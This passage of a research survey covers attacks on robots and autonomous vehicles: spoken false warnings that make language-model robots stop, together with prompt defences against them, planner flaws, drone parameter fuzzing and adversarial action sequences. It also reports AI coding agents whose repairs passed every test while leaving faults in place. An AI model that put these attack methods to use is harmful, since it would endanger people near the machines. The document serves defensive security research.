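The two prompts that prevented the most stops were one telling the model to ignore all audio and one telling it to wait for three consistent signals within five seconds. With the five strongest phrases, the first reduced the average stop rate from 67.6% to 11.7%, and the second reduced it to 9.1%. But with the prompt to ignore audio, every model kept less than 7% of its response to genuine hazards, and GPT-5-Nano kept only 0.6%.

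This trade-off is hard to avoid with a prompt. The true and false warnings used the same kind of language, and nothing in the transcript showed whether the speaker was honest, so a rule to disregard such text applies to both. With a prompt to obey only registered voices, the average stop rate was still 57.8%, because the models received speech as text and could not check the voice. The camera helped somewhat, since the models seldom stopped for hazards that the picture could contradict. Yet an explicit instruction to check warnings against the picture raised InternVL3.5's stop rate from 45.0% to 71.0%.

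A robot that does not stop may still fail to continue its task. Steinberg and Gal also counted trials in which the model called a person unnecessarily or only acknowledged the warning. The next table compares results under the ordinary prompt and the prompt that told models to ignore audio, again for the five strongest phrases.

| Model | Stops, ordinary prompt | Any disruption, ordinary prompt | Stops, audio ignored | Any disruption, audio ignored |
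|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.0% | 77.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 70.4% | 70.4% | 1.7% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0% | 96.0% | 10.0% | 98.0% |

Qwen3-VL rarely stopped under the second prompt, but in 88.0% of trials it acknowledged the warning and explained that it would not act on it. Each such reply uses a turn the robot could have spent working, so a steady stream of warnings might delay the robot for as long as the attacker likes. Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without ending it.

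The paper's data support this conclusion much better for Qwen3-VL than for the other models. Gemini-3-Flash had hardly any disruption left in single decisions, although the figure rose to 30.7% in four-turn conversations. Qwen3-VL's result also overstates the attack's effect. The paper reports an increase of 31.5 percentage points over trials without a false warning, which implies that this prompt made the model stall most of the time even without the warning.

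Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker before the text reaches the model, and leaving emergency decisions to separate sensors and hardware. They did not test either remedy. Verification could block a real warning, because the person who notices a child's hand in the machinery may be a visitor whose voice the robot does not know.

### Cautious planners and harmless objects

A self-driving car can stop unnecessarily even when it detects every object correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied the behavioural planner, the part of the driving software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. Their attacker can only add ordinary things to the scene that obey traffic rules, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or another car. The researchers gave the planners the true position and size of every object, so any unnecessary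 stop came from the planner's logic.

The testing tool PlanFuzz automatically recognises unnecessary stops using rules called planning invariants. One rule is that a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object is outside the lane. PlanFuzz adds objects to a simulated scene and moves any that break the rules to the nearest permitted place. It then runs the planner and measures how close the planner's internal comparisons came to triggering a stop. It keeps the scenes that came closest, varies them and tries again. In a test with scenes already known to work, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

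PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners, two from different versions of Baidu's Apollo and one from Autoware, both open-source driving systems. Seven can make the car stop permanently. Another can prevent it from ever changing lanes, so it may never reach its destination, and the last can cause an emergency stop.

The simplest flaw comes down to arithmetic. Apollo assumed that the car was 2.11 metres wide and kept a gap of 0.4 metres from any stationary object. The narrowest urban lanes are about 2.7 metres wide. If there are objects just outside both edges of such a lane, the planner subtracts the gap on each side:

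2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

This is less than the width of the car, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car waits forever. By the same calculation, lanes wider than 2.91 metres would not have this problem.

Autoware had a similar flaw with a larger gap of 1.2 metres. In a simulation, the car stopped about ten metres before two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. They also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane, past a box and a bin, and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which returned a stop decision for every frame. Real sensor data can therefore trigger the flaw, although Autoware did not control the car in this test.

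Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. The others come from deliberate caution, which makes them hard to fix. In the Apollo example, a car in the middle of the lane would pass each object with about 30 centimetres to spare. That may be fine at walking pace but reckless at 50 kilometres per hour, so reducing the required gap could cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. Wan and colleagues suggest a gap that depends on speed, but they note that it would also have to account for road conditions and the size of the vehicle, and leave the design to future work.

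Two later studies instead used the physical scene to deceive a car's perception. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) arranges ordinary roadside objects, in places that road design rules allow, so that the car misperceives the scene and breaks a traffic law. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create a phantom obstacle in the laser scanner of a real car running Autoware, with a safety driver on board. The car braked to a full stop, which the paper calls hazardous in itself. More reliable sensors would help against phantom obstacles, but not against the flaws that PlanFuzz found, because those involved real objects.

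### Robotaxis that stopped in the street

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no technical skill. The group did this shortly before a state commission was due to vote on letting both companies expand. One organiser told NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that the group liked the image of a car with billions of dollars of investment behind it "being disabled by a common traffic cone". A Mission Local reporter watched the group stop a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of a street within 45 minutes.

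According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, a car disabled with a cone stays where it is until a technician resets it. In the protesters' experience, company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes, and Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the cones had little effect on its fleet. That is plausible for one car on a quiet street, but even a few stopped cars can obstruct other people if someone chooses where they stop. The protesters wrote that they had trapped drivers on a block by stalling a robotaxi at each end.

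Accidents show what can happen when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stood at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights on. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, the blackout caused so many requests at once that the answers came late, which added to the congestion. Remote confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it works badly when a whole fleet needs it at the same time.

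A more dangerous case followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across the city. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported several rear-end collisions, emergency buttons that did not work and waits of nearly two hours. Nobody reported any injuries.

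The police blamed a system malfunction, and there is no evidence of an attack. *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. Baidu had not published a cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly returned in Wuhan's outer districts.

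If the reported cause is right, anyone able to interrupt that connection could have produced the same result without touching a car. Chinese regulators responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. A mandatory national standard, whose final draft was ready in June 2026, would require a car's own onboard system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

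### Drones that lose their signal

A drone would fall if it switched off its motors in mid-air, so its designers have to choose a different fallback. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) explains that when a small drone loses satellite navigation, it typically hovers, tries to fly home or makes an emergency landing. An attacker can trigger this response by jamming the satellite signal with radio noise. A hovering drone remains within the attacker's reach, and a drone that needs satellite navigation to find its way home may not get there.

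A robot's predictable fallback behavior can also let an outsider steer it rather than just stop it. In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) wanted to remove intruding drones safely, because existing anti-drone services mostly just made them stop. They classified consumer drones by how they respond to losing and regaining the satellite signal, and adapted false position signals to each type. *Tractor Beam* reports that they could steer four popular models in any direction with high accuracy in field experiments and simulations. An attacker could exploit the same predictability.

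Having no fallback can be worse. In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024), researchers interrupted the radio link to a Crazyflie, a very small research drone with no safe mode, and it crashed during autonomous flight. Under manual control, it kept following its last command and hovered until a new one arrived. A better fallback may be possible. *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack* (Rigoni, Scremin and Conti, 2024) describes a lightweight method for returning a drone to its take-off point without satellite navigation, and reports that it performs well even in wind.

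### Whether false stops are worth the cost

Many engineers would reply that a robot should stop whenever it is in doubt. A needless stop wastes some time, whereas ignoring a true warning might cost someone a hand. This argument depends on how likely the warning is to be true and on what a stop costs. Suppose the warning is true with probability p, that stopping would then prevent harm H, and that a needless stop costs C. Stopping is the better choice when

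p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1%.

The reply is convincing for a robot arm sorting parcels in a warehouse, an example that Steinberg and Gal use. When the arm stops, the parcels wait and nobody is in danger, so it makes sense to stop for every warning and let a person check, even if most warnings are false. An attacker could make the delays expensive by repeating the false alarm, but staff can look for the source while the arm is stopped. It is more worrying that staff might get used to false alarms and begin to ignore real ones, a possibility that Steinberg and Gal raise but did not test.

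On the Wuhan ring road, C included the risk that another car would hit a stationary taxi at speed, or hit a passenger trying to walk away from it. Stopping and driving on were both dangerous, so following a rule to stop whenever in doubt would not guarantee the safer choice. If the cars had only lost their connection, their cameras and steering probably still worked, and driving slowly to the next exit might have been safer than stopping in the middle lane. For a car with failed brakes or cameras, an immediate stop might still be the least bad choice.

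The risk of stopping can also change within seconds. A care robot can safely halt before it lifts someone out of a chair. Halfway through the lift, its best response to a warning may be to lower the person back into the chair before stopping, which takes several more movements and a working controller.

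## Permitted settings that make a machine unstable

Some permitted commands change how a controller works. An operator can send a drone a new maximum speed, a new limit on how far it may tilt, or a new gain, which sets how strongly the controller corrects an error. Each command changes how the drone carries out later movements until someone sends a different value, but does not move the drone by itself.

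If a gust tips a drone two degrees to the left, a controller with a low gain corrects so weakly that the drone drifts off course. A controller with a very high gain corrects so strongly that the drone tips to the right, then back to the left, and the swings may grow until it crashes. Which gains are too low or too high depends on the drone's weight, its motors and its other settings.

Operators sometimes need to change settings in flight, for example when the drone's load changes. ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source programs for controlling drones and other vehicles, therefore accept new values by radio from a ground station. An attacker who can forge the ground station's messages can send a harmful value, and so can a dishonest operator.

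Someone with that much access could also fly the drone into a building. Kim, Kim and colleagues argue in *RVFUZZER* (2019) that a changed setting is harder to notice because it takes only one ordinary command, and that an insider could later claim to have followed the manual. They accept that an insider working alone could change the drone's route instead. The attack therefore makes most sense when someone else is watching the flight or will investigate it afterwards.

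### Missing checks and wrong ranges

The software should check each new value against a documented range, and this can fail in two ways. In a range implementation bug, the check is missing or wrongly coded. For example, the documentation might allow a gain of 0 to 10 while the software also accepts 50. A programmer can fix this by making the code match the documentation. In a range specification bug, the check is coded correctly but the documented range is wrong. For example, the software accepts a gain of 8, as documented, and the drone becomes unstable. To fix this, somebody has to work out which values are safe.

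Kim and colleagues built a testing tool, RVFuzzer, to find both kinds of bug without access to the source code. It runs the real control program with a simulated quadcopter on a mission with sharp turns and changes settings through ordinary ground-station commands. It looks for instability rather than program crashes, because the software can keep running normally while the drone falls.

RVFuzzer instead uses the flight log. The controller works in stages, turning a target position into a target speed and then into a target acceleration. At each stage the log records the value the controller aimed for, r, and the value the sensors measured, x. The tool averages the gap between them over a stretch of flight of length w:

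deviation(t) = (1/w) ∫ |r(s) − x(s)| ds, for s from t to t + w

The absolute value matters because a swinging drone errs in both directions. If it flies 2 metres per second too fast half the time and 2 metres per second too slow the other half, the errors cancel in an ordinary average, but this measure gives 2 metres per second. RVFuzzer reports instability when the deviation exceeds a threshold that the researchers derived from 31 test missions. It also compares the controller's targets with the mission, in case the drone is accurately following the wrong target.

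To find the upper limit of a setting, the tool first tests the midpoint between the default value and the maximum. If the flight is stable, the tool tests a higher midpoint next, and if not, a lower one. It finds the lower limit the same way. This saves many flights, but it assumes that once a value is too high, all higher values are also too high.

The tool found 89 bugs, 42 in ArduPilot and 47 in PX4. Of these, 63 were implementation bugs and 26 were specification bugs. Developers had already fixed two of the 89 independently. By the time of publication, they had confirmed eight of the other 87 and patched seven. The rest were still under review.

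Kim and colleagues point out that developers must check each bug on many vehicles and in many conditions, so the slow response doesn't necessarily mean that the other reports were wrong. But the tests used only one model of quadcopter, and ArduPilot and PX4 support many different machines. A gain that makes this quadcopter unstable may suit a heavier one, so some of the specification bugs may exist because one documented range has to cover all of these machines.

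### A speed limit that trapped the vehicle

One of the patched bugs was in the ArduPilot code that handles speed changes during a mission. The documentation allowed speeds down to 0.2 metres per second, but the code used a minimum of 1 metre per second. The code also checked the current mission speed, rather than the requested one, against this minimum.

| Command | What the old code checked | Mission speed afterwards |
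|---|---|---|
| Slow down from 10 to 0.2 m/s | Is 10 at least 1? Yes, so accept | 0.2 m/s |
| Speed up from 0.2 to 10 m/s | Is 0.2 at least 1? No, so ignore | 0.2 m/s |

The vehicle could slow to below the minimum speed but never speed up again. A delivery drone with a kilometre left to fly would need 83 minutes instead of 100 seconds, and its battery would probably run out on the way.

The patch lowered the minimum to 0.2 metres per second and compared it with the requested speed. The corrected comparison was the more important change, because with a lower minimum alone, a request for 0.1 metres per second would still have passed the check and trapped the vehicle. An attacker can still slow a patched vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, but the operator can now reverse the change.

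This bug has features of both categories. The harmful value was within the documented range, as in a specification bug, but the range was reasonable and the fault was in the code.

### Other settings and the wind

RVFuzzer first varied each setting with all the others at their defaults, then repeated the search with the others at the ends of their own valid ranges. One PX4 setting limits how fast the drone may pitch (tip forwards or backwards). With the other settings at their defaults, it was safe between 6.7 and 1,800 degrees per second. When the other settings varied, the safe range shrank to between 6.7 and 220.1, and the unsafe share of the documented range rose from 0.4% to 88.1%.

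When two other pitch settings are high, the controller responds aggressively to tiny errors, and a low limit on the pitch rate keeps that response under control. Raising the limit removes this restraint. The new value looks harmless, and would be with default settings. An attacker could therefore destabilise a drone by changing only this limit if the owner has already raised the other two settings.

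A pitch rate in the unsafe 88.1% of the documented range is dangerous only in combination with certain other values. Cutting the range to 220.1 would remove the danger but also forbid many combinations that work well in flight. Ten of the 26 specification bugs grew when other settings varied.

Kim and colleagues then tested four settings in simulated wind. Medium wind blew at 5 metres per second horizontally or 1 vertically, and strong wind blew at 10 horizontally or 3 vertically. The table shows how much of each documented range was unsafe.

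| Setting | No wind | Medium wind | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum tilt (ArduPilot) | 0% | 0% | 13.2% |
| Maximum tilt (PX4) | 0.4% | 9.1% | 16.8% |
| Maximum roll rate (PX4) | 87.9% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Roll gain (PX4) | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.5% |

Wind had a clear effect on the two tilt limits and almost none on the other two settings. A quadcopter moves sideways by tilting, so with a low tilt limit it cannot push hard enough against the wind. Low values are therefore the dangerous ones, even though they look cautious. In one simulated delivery, a drone with a low tilt limit failed to make a sharp turn around a tall building in strong wind and never reached its destination. The same limit might be safe on a calm day, so checking the number alone cannot show whether it is safe.

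### Thousands of unstable combinations

RVFuzzer tested other settings only at their defaults and limits, so it could miss dangerous combinations of values in between. Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) searched for these combinations in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful* using a tool called LGDFuzzer, which varied 20 ArduPilot settings together. Each simulated flight took 20 to 120 seconds, too long to test every combination, so they trained a neural network on logs of stable flights to predict a drone's next state from its current state, sensor readings and settings.

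A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters its best candidates, then searched for settings that made the predicted state differ most from the logged one. The researchers tested the resulting 2,319 combinations in simulated flights and confirmed that 2,036 were faulty.

| Result | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Possible loss of thrust | 968 |
| Refused before take-off but accepted in flight | 564 |
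| Departure from the route | 500 |
| Drone stuck in one place | 2 |
| Crash | 2 |

Few of these combinations caused a crash in the simulator. In the largest group, the motors might not have enough power to reach the state the controller commanded, which can but doesn't always cause a crash. The total isn't comparable with RVFuzzer's 89 bugs, since a single wrong range can contain thousands of bad combinations.

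Tests on real drones show that the danger also exists outside the simulator. Han and colleagues tested 106 of the combinations on real drones and report that they caused crashes or departures from the route. In one flight, the drone left its planned path. The pilot switched it to landing mode by remote control, but it was too unstable to land and kept drifting.

The 564 cases in the second row of the table arose because ArduPilot checks certain settings only before take-off. It refuses to start the motors if those settings look dangerous, but it accepted the same values in flight, when a mistake could make the drone fall. Running the check again for every change seems an obvious remedy, since the drone can usually keep the old value if the new one is rejected.

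Han and colleagues also found that RVFuzzer can miss unstable values. Its search relies on the assumption that instability only gets worse further from the default, which is not always true. For a setting that describes where a motion sensor sits in the drone, the search for the lower limit began by testing −2.5. The flight was stable, so the search moved on to lower values and skipped everything between −2.5 and 0, even though some values between −1 and 0 were unstable.

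LGDFuzzer predicted 727 more bad combinations within the ranges that RVFuzzer's method had judged safe, but the simulator confirmed only 185 of them, about 25%, compared with 88% in the main experiment. The network is useful for deciding what to test, but its predictions still need to be tested.

### Narrow ranges, wide ranges and better shapes

Developers could make a drone more stable by narrowing the ranges of permitted settings, but then it could do less. For example, a drone on an urgent delivery may need to tilt steeply to reach its top speed. LGDFuzzer therefore produces 143 alternative sets of ranges, each balancing stability and adaptability differently. The paper describes three of them.

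| Ranges | Tested combinations allowed | Unstable | Unstable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 28 | 1 | 4% |
| Intermediate | 91 | 29 | 32% |
| Wide | 236 | 133 | 56% |

The narrow set cuts the eight ranges the researchers list by 10% to 49%, and the wide set cuts them by 1.5% to 39%. These cuts show how much flexibility users might have to give up. Over half of the tested combinations that the wide set allows are still unstable. The tool chose those combinations because they looked dangerous, so that share does not measure the risk of an ordinary setting. A range that is narrow in the wrong place can also be unsafe, as the tilt limits show.

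Part of the problem is that a separate range for each setting can describe only a box, while the safe combinations form a different shape. Drone controllers commonly use three gains: k_p for the current error, k_i for the error accumulated over time, and k_d for how fast the error is changing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RouthSearch*, start from a classical condition for stability. In a simple model of the drone, k_i and both factors on the left must be positive, and

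(k_p + a₁)(k_d + a₂) > k_i

where a₁ and a₂ are constants that describe the machine. Suppose a₁ is 0, a₂ is 1 and k_d is 0.5. If k_p is 2, then k_i must be below 3. If k_p is 0.5, then k_i must be below 0.75. A k_i of 1 is therefore stable in one case and unstable in the other. A fixed range for k_i must either allow a dangerous combination or forbid a safe one.

Real drones depart from this formula because of sensor noise, details of the software and the type of flight. RouthSearch therefore uses the formula as a starting point and finds the actual boundary through simulated flights. Across eight flight modes of ArduPilot and PX4, 92.0% of the combinations it ruled out were actually bad, and it missed 15.3% of the bad ones. The miss rate ranged from 2.6% for returning home to 31.2% for flying a zigzag. Blocking the combinations it rules out would prevent most accidental mistakes, but an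 attacker could look for the bad ones it missed.

The safe region also changed with the flight mode. Stopping and returning home are modes too, so bad settings can disable the fallback actions meant to deal with them. In one simulation, gains within the documented ranges made a drone circle its launch point without landing, because the software starts the landing only when the drone is close enough to that point. In another, a drone with bad gains kept circling after a command to brake, and the brake mode ignores the pilot's controls.

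Testing a repaired machine may not reveal every bad setting either. Dan (2026), in *RoboDx*, planted known faults in the software of a simulated wheeled robot and asked AI coding agents to repair it. In one example, a steering gain ten times too low made the robot fail 6 of 21 test missions. A missing speed cap alone caused no failures, but the two faults together caused 16. An agent corrected the gain, and the robot then passed every test even though the speed cap was still missing. Anyone who later lowered the gain would bring back the more serious failure.

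On 50 tasks with two faults, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 49 repairs that passed all the tests, but only 17 removed both faults. In 18 of the other 32, the remaining fault was a setting whose correct value the documentation did not give. When the documentation described the correct form of every hidden fault, the model removed both faults in 14 of 19 repairs that passed. Documenting correct values therefore seems to help with repairs as well as checks, although these tasks may also have been easier in other ways.

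### Newer searches

Recent tools have found many more bugs in the same programs. *ConTest* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 253 bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, 58 of them previously unknown, and the vendors acknowledged 54. The tool chooses what to test next using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves somewhat like energy and should fall as a stable machine settles down. If it does not fall, the machine may be unstable. The paper proves a guarantee on how effectively the method finds bugs, provided the errors in its model of the vehicle stay within a known bound.

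*ADGFUZZ*, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues presented at the computer security conference NDSS in February 2026, starts from the source code instead. The team had earlier found that 28% of a sample of 207 logic errors in ArduPilot came from faulty assignments, the lines of code that calculate a value and store it. Their tool traces which variables feed into each calculation, matches the variables' names with the names of settings and commands, and varies the matching inputs together.

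In simulations of a quadcopter, a fixed-wing aircraft and a ground vehicle, ADGFuzz found 87 bugs, 78 of them new. In 26 cases an aircraft could fall to the ground, in 15 a vehicle left its route, and in 46 the control software crashed. The developers had confirmed 16 of the bugs for fixing. Most of the bugs needed only one input to trigger. ADGFuzz also reports that the software often lacks range checks, which makes it easier to trigger errors from numbers too large for it to handle. RVFuzzer had found dozens of missing or faulty checks in the same software seven years earlier.

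About a dozen of the bugs needed two or three inputs. One of these involved two motor and battery settings, each within its documented range. Neither affected the drone when changed alone, but together they caused one of its four motors to shut down in mid-air. One setting made the software overcompensate for a weak battery, which could reduce that motor's thrust command to zero. The other then made the signal to the motor so low that the motor's electronics treated it as lost.

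Another bug made the software report false progress. A ground vehicle with a bad speed setting drove at 20 metres per second instead of 5 and missed its delivery points, but the software recorded each one as reached. An operator relying on the mission status would have seen a successful delivery, because the software estimated the vehicle's progress mainly from the planned speed and the elapsed time, without checking its actual position.

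The studies tested different versions and vehicles and counted different things as bugs, so their totals of 89, 253 and 87 do not show whether drones are becoming safer. The search for such flaws is becoming more automated. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) works towards autonomous discovery of logic flaws in open-source drone software. The problem also extends to industrial control systems, where researchers at Georgia Tech found in 2026 tests that staying within the rules was not always enough to keep them safe.

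### Settings and learned policies

These studies mainly tested conventional control software, and their results apply only partly to robots with learned policies. A typical VLA has no output for a gain or a tilt limit, so a patch in front of its camera can't change one. An attacker would need access to the command link or the configuration files, or a robot whose AI model is allowed to change these settings.

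*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this last kind. When a simulated drone starts to fly abnormally, a language model receives the type of problem, the current settings and their documented ranges, and returns new values. In tests on 1,421 combinations of settings known to cause trouble, DeepSeek repaired 97%, usually at the first attempt, and Qwen repaired 82% in up to five attempts.

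The result shows that a language model can often find stable settings, but the study did not compare it with restoring the default values, which might have worked as well. The repair also begins only after the drone has started to misbehave, which may be too late near the ground. The model is instructed to stay within the documented ranges, but these can contain unstable combinations. If an attacker could influence the model's input, the model itself might choose a harmful setting.

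A policy that cannot change settings still depends on them. In *GOTT*, a scale converts the policy's outputs into hand movements. If someone changed that scale from 8 millimetres to 80, the same output would request a movement ten times as long. A check on the policy's raw output would miss this because the output is unchanged, but a check on the final movement in physical units could catch it.

Learned action spaces also tend to set a separate range for each degree of freedom. *OpenVLA* does this, so a command can combine seven values that are each common in the training data but never occurred together. The drone studies show why separate limits cannot rule out dangerous combinations, though they do not show that these unseen combinations are dangerous for a robot arm.

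A bad gain stays in force until someone changes it, while a single bad movement may last a twentieth of a second before the next command replaces it. Testing is harder for a household robot than for a drone. RVFuzzer can measure how far a drone strays from its target because the mission defines where it should go. A robot arm can put a cup on a shelf along many different paths, so its distance from any one of them is a poor measure of danger. A tester would have to measure something else, such as the force of a collision, in a simulator that reproduces physical contact well.

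## Harm built from a series of permitted actions

Suppose a validator allows a robot's hand to move at most 10 millimetres per command, and an attacker adds 1 millimetre to the left to every command. If the policy asks for 6 millimetres to the left, the hand moves 7, which is still below the limit. After 200 commands, each within the limit, the extra movement adds up to 20 centimetres, enough to carry the hand from a cup to a pan of hot oil beside it. At ten commands per second, this takes 20 seconds.

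The errors have to point mostly the same way to add up. If each fell to the left or right at random, they would largely cancel, and the typical displacement after 200 commands would be about √200, or 14 millimetres. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker in a safety test. Tightening the limit on each command does not help much, because keeping the total below 1 centimetre would require a limit of 0.05 millimetres, and the hand would then need 20 seconds to move a centimetre on purpose.

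The policy may detect the hand's drift in the next image and steer it back. How far the hand strays then depends on whether the attacker can add errors faster than the policy corrects them. The 2024 patch attacks chose a wrong value for each movement separately, but an attacker can often do more damage with the same effort by planning several movements ahead.

### Spending a budget over several steps

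Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied an attacker who directly alters an agent's actions. The agents had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize reward. The attacker can read the agent's parameters and run a copy of its environment, but has a limited budget for changing the actions. This budget might represent the energy needed to disturb a motor or the largest change that would go unnoticed.

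The simpler of their two attacks works step by step. At each time t it picks the change δ_t that most reduces the agent's expected reward, as long as the change is no larger than a fixed budget b:

‖δ_t‖ ≤ b

Here ‖δ_t‖ is the size of the change across all of the action's dimensions. If the attacker changes one of an action's two commands by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the size is 0.7 when the changes are added, or 0.5 when they are treated as the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle and the size is the longest side. Lee and colleagues tried both measures. The attack tends to concentrate on one command with the first measure and to spread over several with the second.

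The look-ahead attack has one budget B for a whole window of H steps:

‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δ_H‖ ≤ B

In the look-ahead attack, the attacker simulates the next steps in a copy of the environment, estimates where changes would do the most harm, and divides the budget accordingly. After each real step, the attacker subtracts the budget used and replans the remaining steps, since the agent may not have moved as predicted. With a budget of 3 for five steps, the step-by-step attack gets 0.6 at every step regardless of its importance, while the look-ahead attack can save its budget for the steps that matter.

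The main experiment used Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft using one command for the main engine and one for the side thrusters. Lee and colleagues gave both attacks the same total budget, testing budgets of 3, 4 and 5 over windows of five and ten steps, with ten episodes for each attack. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack clearly lowered the agent's reward. With a budget of 5, the step-by-step attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack lowered the reward severely. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened both attacks. The paper shows the rewards as box plots without exact figures, so the look-ahead attack's advantage is hard to quantify.

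The advantage also shrank as the budget grew, because a large enough budget does serious damage even without planning. The changes were also substantial, since each Lunar Lander command runs from −1 to 1 and a change of 0.6 at every step is 30% of that range. The experiment supports the claim that planning makes an attack more efficient, but it doesn't show that barely noticeable changes are enough.

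Lee and colleagues also compared ways of distributing the attack over time. A few strong changes often gave the lander time to recover, for example by firing its engine again before it hit the ground. Many weaker changes pushed it further off course until it could not return. In one episode, the lander touched down, lifted off again and hovered until time ran out, while a different type of agent under the same kind of attack crashed at once. The hovering lander never crashed but still lost reward for burning fuel, so lost reward is only a rough guide to physical harm.

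The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this work with first extending such attacks from an agent's observations to its actions, although Lee and colleagues' own overview lists an earlier method that disturbs actions. The survey also describes LcBT, a later black-box attack on continuous actions, so attackers no longer always need to read the agent's parameters.

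### Making a walking robot fall

A heavy robot falling on someone is a more serious failure than a lander burning too much fuel. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for sequences of small disturbances that would topple ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their main target was a learned walking controller that rarely failed in the field. A team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots that explore tunnels and caves.

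The researchers trained a second neural network, the adversary, to make the robot fall. It received the same information as the walking controller. Fifty times a second, it could change the robot's speed and turning commands, add an error to its sense of its own orientation, and push on its feet:

| What the adversary could change | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s in either direction |
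| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees) |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3 degrees on each axis |
| Pushes on the feet | 15 newtons on each axis, about the weight of 1.5 kg |

A speed of 0.5 metres per second is a slow walk. The adversary could not jump between extremes, because each value could change by only a tenth of its maximum per step. Reaching that speed from a standstill took at least 0.2 seconds.

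Shi and colleagues then trained separate adversaries with access to one, two or all three kinds of disturbance. In simulation, no adversary limited to one kind (speed and turning commands, orientation errors or pushes) could make the robot fall. Adversaries with any two kinds succeeded, as did the one with all three. The paper does not report how often each adversary succeeded.

The test on the real robot combined commands with orientation errors but left out the pushes, which the researchers could not reproduce accurately outside the simulator. On flat ground, the robot kept its balance when they limited the orientation error to 2 degrees and lost it when the limit was 3 degrees, as in simulation. To avoid damaging the robot, they stopped the test before it hit the ground. The test is therefore good evidence that the attack destabilises the real robot, but the complete falls happened only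 in the simulator.

An error of 3 degrees is plausible, since the peak error was close to that when the researchers compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements on flat indoor ground. However, natural errors would have to come at the right moments to help an attacker who controls only the speed commands, and the paper did not test that case. An attacker who has taken over only the command link, as was possible with the Vision 60, could still walk a robot into a person or off a ledge. The ANYmal results suggest that this attacker could not make a robot with a good controller trip on flat ground by commanding slow speeds, but the search may have missed weaknesses.

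Wider command ranges can be dangerous by themselves. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025) randomly disturbed the speed and turning commands of a simulated two-legged robot as it tried to walk forwards at 0.5 metres per second. With disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second, all 100 runs succeeded. When the limits rose to 0.7 metres per second and 2 radians per second, only 12 did, although training on attacks helped considerably. This doesn't conflict with the ANYmal result, because two-legged robots are harder to balance than four-legged ones and these turning commands were up to four times as fast.

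### Extreme values, timing and terrain

The adversary that Shi and colleagues trained at first tended to switch abruptly between the largest positive and largest negative values, which are numeric edge cases. The researchers considered this switching unrealistic and added a penalty that made the changes smoother. The robot still fell, so extreme values, though an easy way to topple it, were not necessary.

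They also tried rewarding the adversary for lowering the robot's own reward, much as Lee and colleagues had done. That adversary learned to make the robot follow commands badly and strain its motors, because command-following and motor strain count heavily in a walking robot's reward, but it failed to make the robot fall. Poor performance and dangerous behaviour are different goals, and an attack that achieves one may miss the other. In simulation, with further changes to its reward, the adversary could also combine commands and orientation errors to make the robot's body strike its own front leg, or to push a knee motor beyond its torque limit.

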